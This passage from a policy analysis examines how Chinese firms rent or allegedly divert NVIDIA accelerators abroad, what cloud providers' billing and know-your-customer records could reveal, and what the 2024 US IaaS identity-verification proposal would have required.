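| ByteDance | Aolani | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 82,000 | Planned, partly paid for |
| ByteDance | Not named | Indonesia | Over 7,000 B200s | 16,000 | Under consideration |
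| ByteDance, through Spring | Nscale | Norway | Over 2,000 B200s | 4,500 | In use |
| Tencent | A Japanese provider | Japan | 15,000 B200s | 34,000 | Agreed |

Even if every plan goes ahead, these add up to about 137,000 H100-equivalents, less than a seventh of the million in the estimates. The rest comes from larger sites whose size is disputed, such as the one in Johor, and from allowances for unreported deals.

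The Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026 that such rentals were neither secret nor illegal under US law at the time, although BIS has since claimed that a 2023 rule already covered data centers that mainly serve Chinese companies. Carnegie also expects much of Southeast Asia's new capacity to serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. Contracts that long would help the cross-check, because the capacity would appear in the providers' records whatever date a declaration described.

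Cross-border rentals can be hard to detect even when the chips are easy to find. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. Most of this would not have appeared in data traffic between the two countries, but the data center would still have had a customer to bill.

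### Megaspeed

Lawful rental and alleged smuggling are hardest to tell apart in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud provider registered in Singapore that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found in commercial import records that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary soon bought nearly $2 billion worth of NVIDIA products. Bloomberg later used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records up to November 2025 to put the total at $4.6 billion and 136,000 GPUs, according to Crypto News Navigator. The second country and the longer period probably explain most of the difference.

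More than half of the 136,000 chips, or over 68,000, were Blackwells. When NVIDIA's staff visited Megaspeed's data centers, they saw only a few thousand Blackwells.

Possible innocent explanations are that the chips were in storage or at sites NVIDIA did not visit. Megaspeed rents capacity to Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites, so it has a customer large enough to use them. Thairath Online reports that NVIDIA has repeatedly said it found no evidence of diversion.

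US officials suspect that chips went to China. They opened an investigation in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025, and NVIDIA put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Bloomberg's customs data still show a batch of Blackwells arriving late in 2025. Most of the chips in the Times' records had come through the US branch of a Chinese company, so they might still have arrived if NVIDIA had refused to sell.

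On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, so they need a license to buy US technology and will probably not get one. The department cited a risk of diversion, Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation but has not charged the company, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

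A few days later, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwells in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). Her link to the data center does not establish that the chips had belonged to Megaspeed.

Megaspeed's rental records would help to show where the missing chips are. If they showed that Alibaba and others were renting some 60,000 Blackwells in Malaysia and Indonesia, and the electricity bills matched, the missing chips would be accounted for. If customers were renting only a few thousand, the rest would have to be idle, sold or in China.

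But Megaspeed's records would not be a very independent check. Its Malaysian subsidiary borrowed money from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Megaspeed's customer Alibaba, and pledged its entire business as collateral, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Apex is also on the list. Alibaba calls the listing a mistake and says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

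### Moonshot AI

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy chief, wrote that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had acquired servers with NVIDIA's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, probably for training. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* does not give the number of chips, the site or the operator. Moonshot did not respond at the time, and the Chinese embassy called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded." According to Combs, Kratsios had a year earlier played down the danger of Chinese companies misusing data centers abroad, saying that large training runs were "actually pretty easy to flag."

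The legal position depends on what "acquired" means. If a Thai provider owned the servers and Moonshot rented time on them, the arrangement was similar to ByteDance's in Malaysia. If Moonshot bought the servers, it would have needed a license.

Four unnamed sources told CNBC that Moonshot also wanted to rent Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026). One of them mentioned clusters of 8,000 or more. Providers reportedly wanted 30% to 50% more up front from Moonshot than from other customers, to protect themselves against a future ban on remote access. None of the sources said that a deal had been closed, so these chips should not be counted as rented compute.

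The third report concerns chips inside China. Documents filed with regulators in Beijing described an August 2026 contract for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with NVIDIA's B300 chips, and gave the servers' location as China. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's China Spy Fallout Deepens* reports that Moonshot disputes the documents, and that they no longer mentioned the company after Bloomberg asked about them. If the documents were right, somebody may have exported the servers illegally, but Moonshot's use of them would be a domestic rental, which the cross-check would not cover.

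Moonshot's interest in foreign chips is fairly clear. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant, as saying that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centers than other Chinese developers do.

### Keeping smuggled chips out of the count

A rented chip stays in the host state's inventory, while a chip smuggled into China becomes part of China's, if China declares it at all. Estimates of smuggling are at least as uncertain as those of rental. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. ChinaTalk's April figure was 452,000.

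Adding a smuggling estimate to a rental estimate risks counting some chips twice, because the same companies and countries appear in both. Megaspeed's missing Blackwells, for example, could be counted in either. Chips can also move from one group to the other. The Decoder cites a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained on Blackwells that had been shipped out of data centers in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that the suspected intermediary is a company behind Thailand's national AI program. Siam AI, a Thai provider mentioned in the coverage, denies any involvement and says it imports chips for its own use, according to The Edge Singapore.

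### Customers from other countries

A company from Munich, Bengaluru or Dubai that rents accelerators in Virginia is using compute across a border, just as ByteDance does in Malaysia. King's figures suggest that this group could be large. US cloud providers hold about 80% of the advanced AI compute sold since 2022, so companies elsewhere that need a lot of it will often have to rent from them. If Chinese companies rent about 1 million of the 9 million H100-equivalents on the market, 8 million are left for everyone else, including American companies. King does not separate the American customers from European, Indian or Gulf ones.

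Some of this would count as domestic use, because large US providers also run data centers in Europe, India and the Gulf. For example, a German company that rents from Microsoft in Frankfurt is a domestic user in Germany's accounts.

American laboratories also rent heavily. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud providers, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave for OpenAI and Google and Amazon for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. These providers are all American, but some of them have data centers in many countries, so knowing who owns the chips doesn't tell us where a laboratory's work runs. Anthropic and Microsoft have also signed deals worth billions of dollars with Nscale, as Morales notes. A US declaration of compute used abroad would have to include any of that capacity outside the United States.

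### The matrix that nobody has published

The cross-check needs capacity figures broken down by both host state and customer state, and no public source provides them. The figure for Chinese customers is a rough total of the compute they rent abroad, which can't be compared with Malaysia's inventory without knowing how much of it is in Malaysia. Public data on host states covers import rankings, megawatts and investment, but doesn't identify the users. A few reported leases each give part of the figure for one pair of host and customer states.

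The providers could supply much of the remaining information. King writes that if they track how much compute they rent to Chinese companies, they do not, as far as she knows, share those figures with the public or the US government. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

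## What does a cloud provider know about its customers?

The American providers that would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese companies could probably have made a rough estimate. A provider knows how many chips each customer has rented because it bills for them, but it may not know who owns the customer, since it can get paid without finding out.

### The rental record, field by field

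Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what providers already record. They read the privacy policies of large and small firms, from Amazon Web Services to Lambda Labs, and held six interviews with providers. Most of the fields that a comparison with state declarations would need turn out to be routine business data:

| Field | How the provider gets it | Main weakness |
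|---|---|---|
| Contracting entity | Billing | May be a subsidiary, a shell company or a reseller |
| Payer | Billing | May not be the user |
| Ultimate parent | Must ask the customer | The answer needs checking |
| Chip type and number | Billing | Few: the provider hands out the chips itself |
| Site | Its own list of which servers it assigned | The contract may name only a region |
| Reservation period | Billing | Extensions and early exits change it |
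| Hours used | Billing for on-demand rentals; must infer it for reserved ones | Customers pay for reserved chips even when they are idle |
| Power | Maintenance data; must infer what it means | Not proportional to the computation done |
| Network traffic | Maintenance data, sometimes billing; must infer what it means | Shows patterns, not content |

The most reliable fields in a provider's customer records are those describing hardware use. Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter the record of which machines it ordered and how many hours it had them. Providers bill for on-demand servers by the second or hour, and for reserved servers by longer periods.

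Hours of actual use are harder to establish. A customer with a six-month reservation gets the same bill whether the chips run or sit idle, so the provider has to look at power draw or how busy the chips are. This is another reason for a declaration to count chips from the moment the customer can use them.

The fields that describe the customer are weaker evidence. Providers collect names, addresses, bank details, tax numbers and sometimes identity documents. They also log the internet addresses, time zones and device languages of the people who sign in. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this. Even genuine details may not identify the customer's ultimate parent. Nscale's customer Spring does have an address in Singapore, but Nscale would have to ask about Spring's ownership to trace it to ByteDance. Payment records can help identify a parent, for instance if a Beijing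 company settles a Singaporean firm's bill, but the parent can avoid this by sending the money to its subsidiary first.

Providers do not normally look at a customer's code or data, and some sell "confidential computing" services that make this technically impossible. If a customer says it is designing drugs, the provider often has no direct way to check.

Even good customer records are of little use if nobody asks for them. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used NVIDIA A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, this came out only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Amazon presumably had a billing record of this use all along, though not necessarily in the university's name.

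### Two proposals for using the records

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on customers who use more than a set amount of computation. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, a threshold that would have covered only a handful of models at the time.

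Above that line, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number, the names of directors and board members, and the nationality, home address and identity number of every beneficial owner. It would check this information against government registries, then watch for changes and report customers that fit a high-risk profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include board members with ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more compute than the leading models need.

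The proposal was partly an argument against banning Chinese customers from the cloud, since a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, while a government can't recall an exported one. Heim and Egan made the same case to BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, and added that standard billing already lets providers monitor and control how much compute each customer uses.

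The form has no line for a parent company, which makes it less useful for checking state declarations. Under the US definition it adopts, beneficial owners are individuals. A large listed company may have no shareholder with 25%, and the people who control its Singapore subsidiary could be of any nationality. A provider could therefore complete the form without recording where the group is headquartered. Adding the line would be easy, but checking the answer would take more work.

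Heim and colleagues later proposed four roles for providers. As securers, they would protect the AI models and data on their machines from theft. As record keepers, they would store information about customers and their usage, much of which they already have. As verifiers, they would check who a customer is, what kind of work it runs and how much computation that takes. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

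Comparing providers' records with states' declarations requires only the record keeping and the identity checks. Heim and colleagues rate the first as highly feasible and the second as likely feasible for large customers, provided that the process is rigorous. They also insist that a company using its own data centers must not escape these requirements by calling the use internal. Firms such as Google and Alibaba both rent out chips and develop AI, so a customer list that left out the firm itself would omit one of the largest users of its data centers.

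Both schemes were proposals, and the US government included parts of the idea in a draft rule in January 2024. Many people were optimistic about the technical side at the time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews the main policy instruments based on hardware or compute controls, and argues that they assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it. This criticism hardly applies to billing data, which providers produce every month. It applies much more to the verifier's role, on which researchers have since run experiments.

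### From chip-hours to operations

Egan and Heim's threshold is a number of operations, while providers bill in chip-hours. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time in seconds and the utilization gives the number of operations, as in Avellar and Grunewald's proposed audits.

Take 10,000 H100s for 90 days, which is 21.6 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 90 days have 7,776,000 seconds. At 40% utilization,

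10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

The bill shows the number of chips and the time, and the chip's specifications give its peak speed for each number format. The utilization and the format itself are less certain:

| Utilization | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 4.6 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 |
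| 100% | 7.7 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the result, although the chips' TPP stays the same. Chips have counters that could show which format a customer uses, but Heim and colleagues say it is unusual to monitor individual customers in such detail. A provider would normally have to assume a format, and often a utilization too.

Small mistakes in this arithmetic can matter. Heim and colleagues write that a training run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. That number of operations was the reporting threshold in a US executive order then in force. By the formula above, that many chips would do 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 would reach the threshold. A provider that looked only at customers with 60,000 or more chips would miss some who could cross the threshold.

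The result is also an upper bound on training compute, because chip-hours measure how much a customer could compute but not what it computed. The 10,000 chips might have trained one large model or twenty small ones, or only answered users' questions. Egan and Heim note that even a company developing a single model may use two to four times as much compute as the training itself, because it refines the model along the way. At that ratio, 3.1 × 10^25 operations would suggest a training run of 0.8 to 1.5 × 10^25.

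If the provider knows nothing about the work, it can say only that no single training run on those chips exceeded the total, and even this holds only if the assumed utilization is high enough. A customer that reached 50% would exceed a bound calculated at 40%, so a cautious inspector should use the bottom row of the table. The bound also does not cover chips that the customer rents elsewhere.

### What the chips were doing

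Verifying an agreement that limited training would require knowing what share of the chip-hours went into training. Heim and colleagues point out that a provider can get a first indication from the order, since a customer who asks for tens of thousands of accelerators with fast links between them probably intends a large training run. The provider can learn more from readings taken from the machines. Earlier classifiers had identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues thought that a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm went to a regulator.

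In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine standard readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs of various jobs on NVIDIA chips. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training runs as training, and its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs. The largest machines in the test had eight chips, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a cluster of 10,000 chips.

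Disguising training as another workload also slows it down. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested four ways of doing this, and they reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. A customer that lost half its speed would need twice as many chip-hours to train the same model, and the extra chip-hours would appear on its bill even if the disguise fooled the classifier.

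### Four kinds of seller

How much of this a seller can see depends on what it sells. The last two columns of the table below follow from what a landlord and a reseller need to know to do business, but individual contracts will differ.

| | Hyperscaler | Neocloud renting whole servers | Colocation landlord | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer it knows | Whoever signed, possibly a reseller | Whoever signed, possibly a reseller | The owner of the servers | The user, or another reseller |
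| Chip type and number | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes, from the order |
| Dates | Yes | Yes | Of the lease on the space | Yes |
| How busy the chips are | Often | Rarely | No | Only if the provider passes it on |
| Power | Per server | Per server | Per rack or room | No |
| Network traffic | Yes | Yes | At most on lines it supplies | No |

A hyperscaler usually keeps a layer of its own software between the customer and the machine, but a neocloud that rents out whole servers may let the customer install and control all the software. The neocloud still controls the network, but Heim and colleagues say it has difficulty telling how busy the chips are. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant does not control the host's operating system, so their accuracy figures don't apply here.

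None of this affects the number of chips, the site or the dates. A neocloud's records are therefore about as useful as a hyperscaler's for checking how much capacity a state's companies rent, but less useful for checking what those companies do with it.

The landlord knows much less. If a company from B owns servers in the landlord's building and rents them out, the landlord knows the company but may never learn who uses the servers. It knows how much electricity they draw, and in the EU, owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their installed power and data traffic. But a draw of about 10 megawatts could come from servers with 10,000 busy H100s or from a great many ordinary servers.

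Training may become recognizable from a building's power draw alone. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but sets that rate on simulated data. An inspector would have to calibrate it on real data, for example from periods known to be free of training. A landlord that does not know what its tenants do has no obvious way to identify such periods.

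A reseller, by contrast, knows the next customer in the chain but depends on the provider for nearly everything about the hardware. A complete record may therefore have to combine the provider's entry for the chips with the reseller's entry for the user. The two firms would need a shared contract or account number to match these entries, and with two resellers in the chain there would be three records to match.

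### Subsidiaries and intermediaries

The simplest way for a user to stay out of the record is to have somebody else sign the contract. The provider's record then correctly identifies the signer but gives the wrong state for the actual user. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries. A company can also rent through a foreign subsidiary for ordinary tax or legal reasons, and a reseller can be a normal business.

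Providers could respond by checking who owns their customers. Egan and Heim would have providers investigate any subletting where relevant, and Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banks, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a customer and its owners. Such checks seem reasonable for a customer renting thousands of chips, though they would be excessive for someone renting one chip for an afternoon. Few customers need thousands of chips, and those that do usually have to negotiate with a sales team anyway. The sales team already wants to know whether the customer can pay, and could ask who owns it at the same time.

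Sign-in data can support these checks. If the engineers of a small Singaporean firm all log in from Beijing, the provider has reason to ask more questions. But this is only a hint, because a Singaporean firm may legitimately employ people in Beijing, and a firm trying to deceive the provider can disguise where its engineers are.

Shell companies have troubled US financial regulators for years, and there is no reason to expect cloud providers to see through them any better. Providers also have less motive to try, since a thorough check may lose them a good customer. US banks were in a similar position when they first had to report large cash transactions. Regulators did not enforce the rule from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low. The number of reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, according to Egan and Heim. Compliance with an ownership check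 would probably also be low without penalties.

### Capacity split among accounts or providers

A customer can also divide its rentals so that each one looks small. Suppose providers had to report only customers with at least 750 H100s, the equivalent of the threshold in the US rule of November 2026. A company could then rent 10,000 chips in 14 batches without appearing in any report. Training one large model on chips scattered like this would be hard, but they would work well for many smaller jobs.

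Heim and colleagues think a provider can fairly easily detect a customer splitting its workload among the provider's own data centers, because the provider has all the data. Splitting among several providers is harder to detect, because somebody would have to add up the providers' figures for each customer. It also isn't suspicious in itself. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI, for example, rents from several providers.

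Two providers could find the customers they have in common through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that keeps the rest of their lists hidden. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, although the authorities have accepted similar sharing of information about cyberattacks. The method also works only if both providers list a customer under the same name. If one lists Spring and the other lists ByteDance, it will find no match, so the ownership checks have to come first.

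Heim and colleagues also argue that a well-chosen threshold makes it impractical to split a training run among providers. Each new generation of leading models needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to spread the next one over more than ten providers, and there may not be that many with enough chips. This is a good argument for very large training runs, but it doesn't help much with checking a declaration of total capacity, in which many small rentals count as much as one big one. Checking such a declaration requires a low reporting threshold, or none.

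### Thresholds on reserved capacity

The timing of a threshold matters as well as its size. Egan and Heim's scheme counts a customer's operations as they run, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, the customer with 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization would trigger the first warning after about 15 days and reach the threshold after 29. If the threshold were instead a number of reserved chips, the provider would have to make its checks before the customer could start.

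A limit on reserved chips would also catch a customer that moves from one provider to the next. At 40% utilization, about 32,500 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the customer spends 30 days with each of three providers, each provider counts 3.3 × 10^25 operations, well below the limit on total operations, but also sees an order for 32,500 chips. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total.

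### Access through a finished model

None of these replies covers a company that uses another developer's finished model. The cloud provider's record names the developer, which rents the chips. The developer knows its customers and how much text the model has processed for each, but many customers may share the same chips, so there is no number of accelerators to report for any one of them. If declarations count compute by who decides what the chips run, naming the developer isn't a false entry, because the customer never controlled the chips.

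Managed platforms, where a customer can train its own model while the provider runs the machines, are a harder case. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief on two bills in the US Congress, notes that the Senate bill covers only IaaS and so would miss companies that train on a managed platform. The House text appears to reach finished models as well. The same choice would arise in defining rented compute for state declarations. If the definition covered only IaaS, a company from B could move its training from rented servers to a managed platform, perhaps with the same provider and on the same chips, and B could then leave that compute out of its declaration without lying.

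## What would the 2024 US proposal have made cloud providers report?

On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to identify all their foreign customers. Providers would have kept most of that information in their own files. They would have sent Commerce an annual account of how they checked identities, and a report whenever a foreign customer arranged to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would not have required them to report how many chips a customer rented.

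### Two executive orders

The Department of Commerce's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have carried out two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, Order 13984, *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, on January 19, 2021. It builds on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that dates from 2015. Hackers abroad were renting American servers, attacking from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could identify them. O'Brien (2021), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, called this a "longstanding, critical, security loophole." The order told Commerce to write rules requiring providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

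President Biden signed the second order, Executive Order 14110, on October 30, 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to report foreign customers who train certain large AI models. It also directed the department to extend the identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers.

The identity checks would have applied to every foreign customer, even one on a free trial, because they were designed to catch hackers, who may need only one cheap server for a week. For testing a state's declaration, this broad coverage is better than the high threshold that Egan and Heim proposed. But tracing a hacker takes a name, an address and a card number, and the number of chips a customer rents is of little use.

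### Which providers it covered

The proposal applies to any "US person" that offers IaaS, including American resellers. US persons are citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. The proposal excludes foreign subsidiaries of American providers. The Department of Commerce agreed with several commenters on an early outline in 2021 that Executive Order 13984 did not cover these subsidiaries.

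This exclusion matters a lot because the cross-check mostly concerns data centers outside the United States. The rule would cover customers of an American provider's Malaysian data center if the provider ran it through a branch. If a Malaysian subsidiary ran it, the rule would probably cover them only if the subsidiary was reselling the parent's capacity.

The proposed rule would have covered foreign providers only if they resold American capacity or operated in the United States. It would apparently have left out Aolani's Malaysian cluster for ByteDance, Nscale's chips in Norway and the Japanese provider's deal with Tencent, which together total about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

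The proposal would have required foreign resellers to run the same identity checks as American providers. Each American provider would have had to make sure its resellers did so, and to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that a reseller had not fixed its failings. The Department of Commerce could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because only the providers knew. Each provider would have had to send the department a list of its foreign resellers, which would have helped an inspector to follow chains of rental contracts.

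### What providers would have collected

Each provider would have had to write and follow a Customer Identification Program, a set of procedures for finding out who its customers are. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have to obtain:

- the customer's name and address and, for a company, the country under whose laws it is organized
- the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment
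- an email address and a telephone number
- the location from which the customer would use the service

The provider would also have to log the IP addresses from which the customer used or managed the account, with dates and times. Commerce left out national identity numbers, which Egan and Heim had wanted for beneficial owners, because it considered them unnecessary and too burdensome to verify.

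The provider could verify these details with documents or by other means, as long as it reached a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity. Its program had to specify when it would refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not reach that belief. The Department of Commerce estimated that identifying a customer, verifying the details and recording them would take an employee 20 minutes on average. An employee may be able to look up a company in a public register in that time, but could hardly trace a chain of shell companies.

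The form defines beneficial owners the same way Egan and Heim's does, so it also has no line for a parent company. A provider renting compute to Spring, ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore, could have completed the form without naming ByteDance.

A foreign group's American subsidiary could have avoided the form altogether. The subsidiary is legally a US person, and the rule would not have applied to its account if all its beneficial owners were US persons too. If the subsidiary had American managers and its parent had no large individual shareholder, a provider might well have concluded that it had nothing to record.

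Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. For a lease of five to seven years, the provider would still have the customer's identity records well after the customer stopped using the chips.

### What Commerce would have received each year

Each provider would have had to send Commerce a certification form, once at the start and then every year, describing how it verified identities and detected malicious activity. The form would also have included the number of its customers, a list of its foreign resellers, and the number of foreign accounts whose holders it had failed to verify, with details of each. Commerce would not have routinely received the customer files, which were meant to be available when investigators asked for them.

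One item on the form would have required providers to describe their "service offerings and customer bases in foreign jurisdictions," which is close to the information needed for the cross-check. A cooperative provider could have answered with a table of customers by country, but the proposal didn't require figures for this item, and a written paragraph would probably have been enough.

Commerce could also give a provider ten days to hand over its written program, assess its compliance and request an audit. A civil fine for a violation could reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a willful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison.

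### Exemptions and special measures

A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification program if it had a good system for detecting and stopping abuse. The Commerce Secretary would consider, among other things, whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and whether it had joined a consortium for sharing data on threats. Large providers would presumably have found it easiest to qualify. Since the Department of Commerce believed that four providers dominated the market, the exemption could have removed the duty to identify customers from the firms with the most customers. Exempt providers would still have had to file the reports on AI training.

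The proposal would also have let the Secretary prohibit or restrict accounts through two "special measures." One would have covered customers in a foreign jurisdiction where a significant number of people used American IaaS for cyberattacks or sold it to those who did. The other would have covered particular foreign persons with a record of doing either. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. The document is inconsistent about when a measure would start. The introduction says 30 days after publication, but the rule itself gives providers 180 days.

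Both measures required evidence of malicious cyber activity, so neither could have been used against a Chinese company just for renting 36,000 chips to train a video model, regardless of what China had declared.

### Reports on AI training

Separately from the identification program, the proposal would have required a provider to report AI training when it had "knowledge" of a deal, made by or for a foreign person, that had led or might lead to the training of a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Knowledge would have included awareness of a high probability, and a provider could not have escaped the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts.

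The Department of Commerce's text gives four examples of when a firm would have to report. In the simplest, a foreign company signs up to train a model covered by the rule on an American provider's machines. In the second, an American firm invests in a foreign developer partly by giving it computing credits, and has reason to believe the developer will use them to train a covered model. The third shows that the duty can begin partway through training, if a model turns out more capable than planned. In the fourth, an American firm trains a covered model for a foreign client on machines in somebody else's building, and the firm, rather than the building's owner, would have to report. In the last two examples, the customer never operates the machines, an arrangement that a rule limited to rented servers might miss.

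Providers had 15 days to file. A foreign reseller had 15 days to report to its American provider, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Each report would contain the customer's identity details and:

- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- its expected start and completion dates
- the model of accelerator used
- how the customer protects the trained model from theft, and any relevant security breaches in the past four years

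The proposal did not specify how large a model had to be to trigger a report. Commerce was to set the technical conditions later, in interpretive rules that it would update as the technology changed. It suggested that the conditions might include a threshold for training compute. Until Commerce issued those rules, no provider could have known which customers it would have to report.

If Commerce had set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure already in Order 14110, ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have reached it in about 36 days, assuming 40% utilization and all the chips working on a single model. On the same assumptions, the 2,000 or so B200s in Norway would have needed about 650 days, so that lease would probably never have led to a report, even if both sites had American providers. Answering users' questions with a finished model would not have counted toward the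 threshold, however many chips it took.

A report could still have given a rough idea of capacity. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would take between about 11,000 H100s (using 8-bit numbers at 60% utilization) and 65,000 (using 16-bit numbers at 20%). Such an estimate could help identify a very large customer, but it could not settle a dispute over a state's declaration. Requiring providers to report the number of chips would have avoided this uncertainty.

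### The comments

Commerce took comments until April 29, 2024, and much of the industry asked it to reconsider. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), which several trade associations sent to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, addressed both the identity checks and the AI reports. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition) signed a joint letter to Raimondo, filed its own comments, and said it had "grave concerns" about the rule's likely effects.

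One objection to the proposal was its cost. *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024) reports that Microsoft asked for the removal of "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements." The Department of Commerce estimated the annualized cost to American firms at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide because Commerce did not know how many firms resell cloud capacity. The low estimate covers 25 providers, and the high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though Commerce thought most of them would not be affected. About 99% of those resellers are small businesses. Commerce refused to exempt small firms because hackers could then use them, but it let resellers adopt their provider's program.

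In 2021, some commenters had already told Commerce that hackers could get past any identity check. According to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse*, Microsoft doubted that requiring providers to verify identities would work against sophisticated attackers, and both Microsoft and Google Cloud said they already had measures against abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology also pointed to the weaknesses of identity checks and saw more promise in the exemption for providers with good abuse prevention (*IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation*, 2024). It wanted Commerce to specify the minimum contents of an abuse prevention program, allow time to set one up, and give providers due process before revoking an exemption.

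This argument is convincing for hackers, who can rent a server with a stolen card, but weaker for companies that rent thousands of accelerators.

Privacy groups objected to how much personal information the rule covered. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) raised concerns about making providers collect and disclose information about users. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* also opposed the rule as a threat to online speech and commerce. These objections are serious, because the rule would have put hobbyists' home addresses and card numbers in a file for investigators. They are much weaker against the cross-check, which needs the names of large companies and could limit what it publishes to national totals.

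Some of the 2021 commenters warned that American firms would lose business under the special measures because foreign customers would move to providers elsewhere. Commerce replied that the Secretary would have to weigh any competitive disadvantage before imposing a measure. Such moves would also weaken the cross-check, because a departing customer's future rental records would be held by a firm that the US government may not be able to compel to hand them over.

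Many of the 2021 commenters supported record-keeping across a broad range of cloud products, and some opposed any exemptions as contrary to the purpose of Order 13984. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the proposal, said it had incorporated many of the 2021 comments. As commenters had asked, the proposal excluded foreign subsidiaries and let providers choose their verification methods. Both provisions would have made the records less useful for comparison with foreign states' declarations.

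### After January 2025

President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended the instruction to require AI training reports. The identity checks and special measures were based on a separate order he had issued in 2021. *House Document 119-13*, a presidential message to the Congress that convened that month, describes the emergency behind the 2021 order as continuing.

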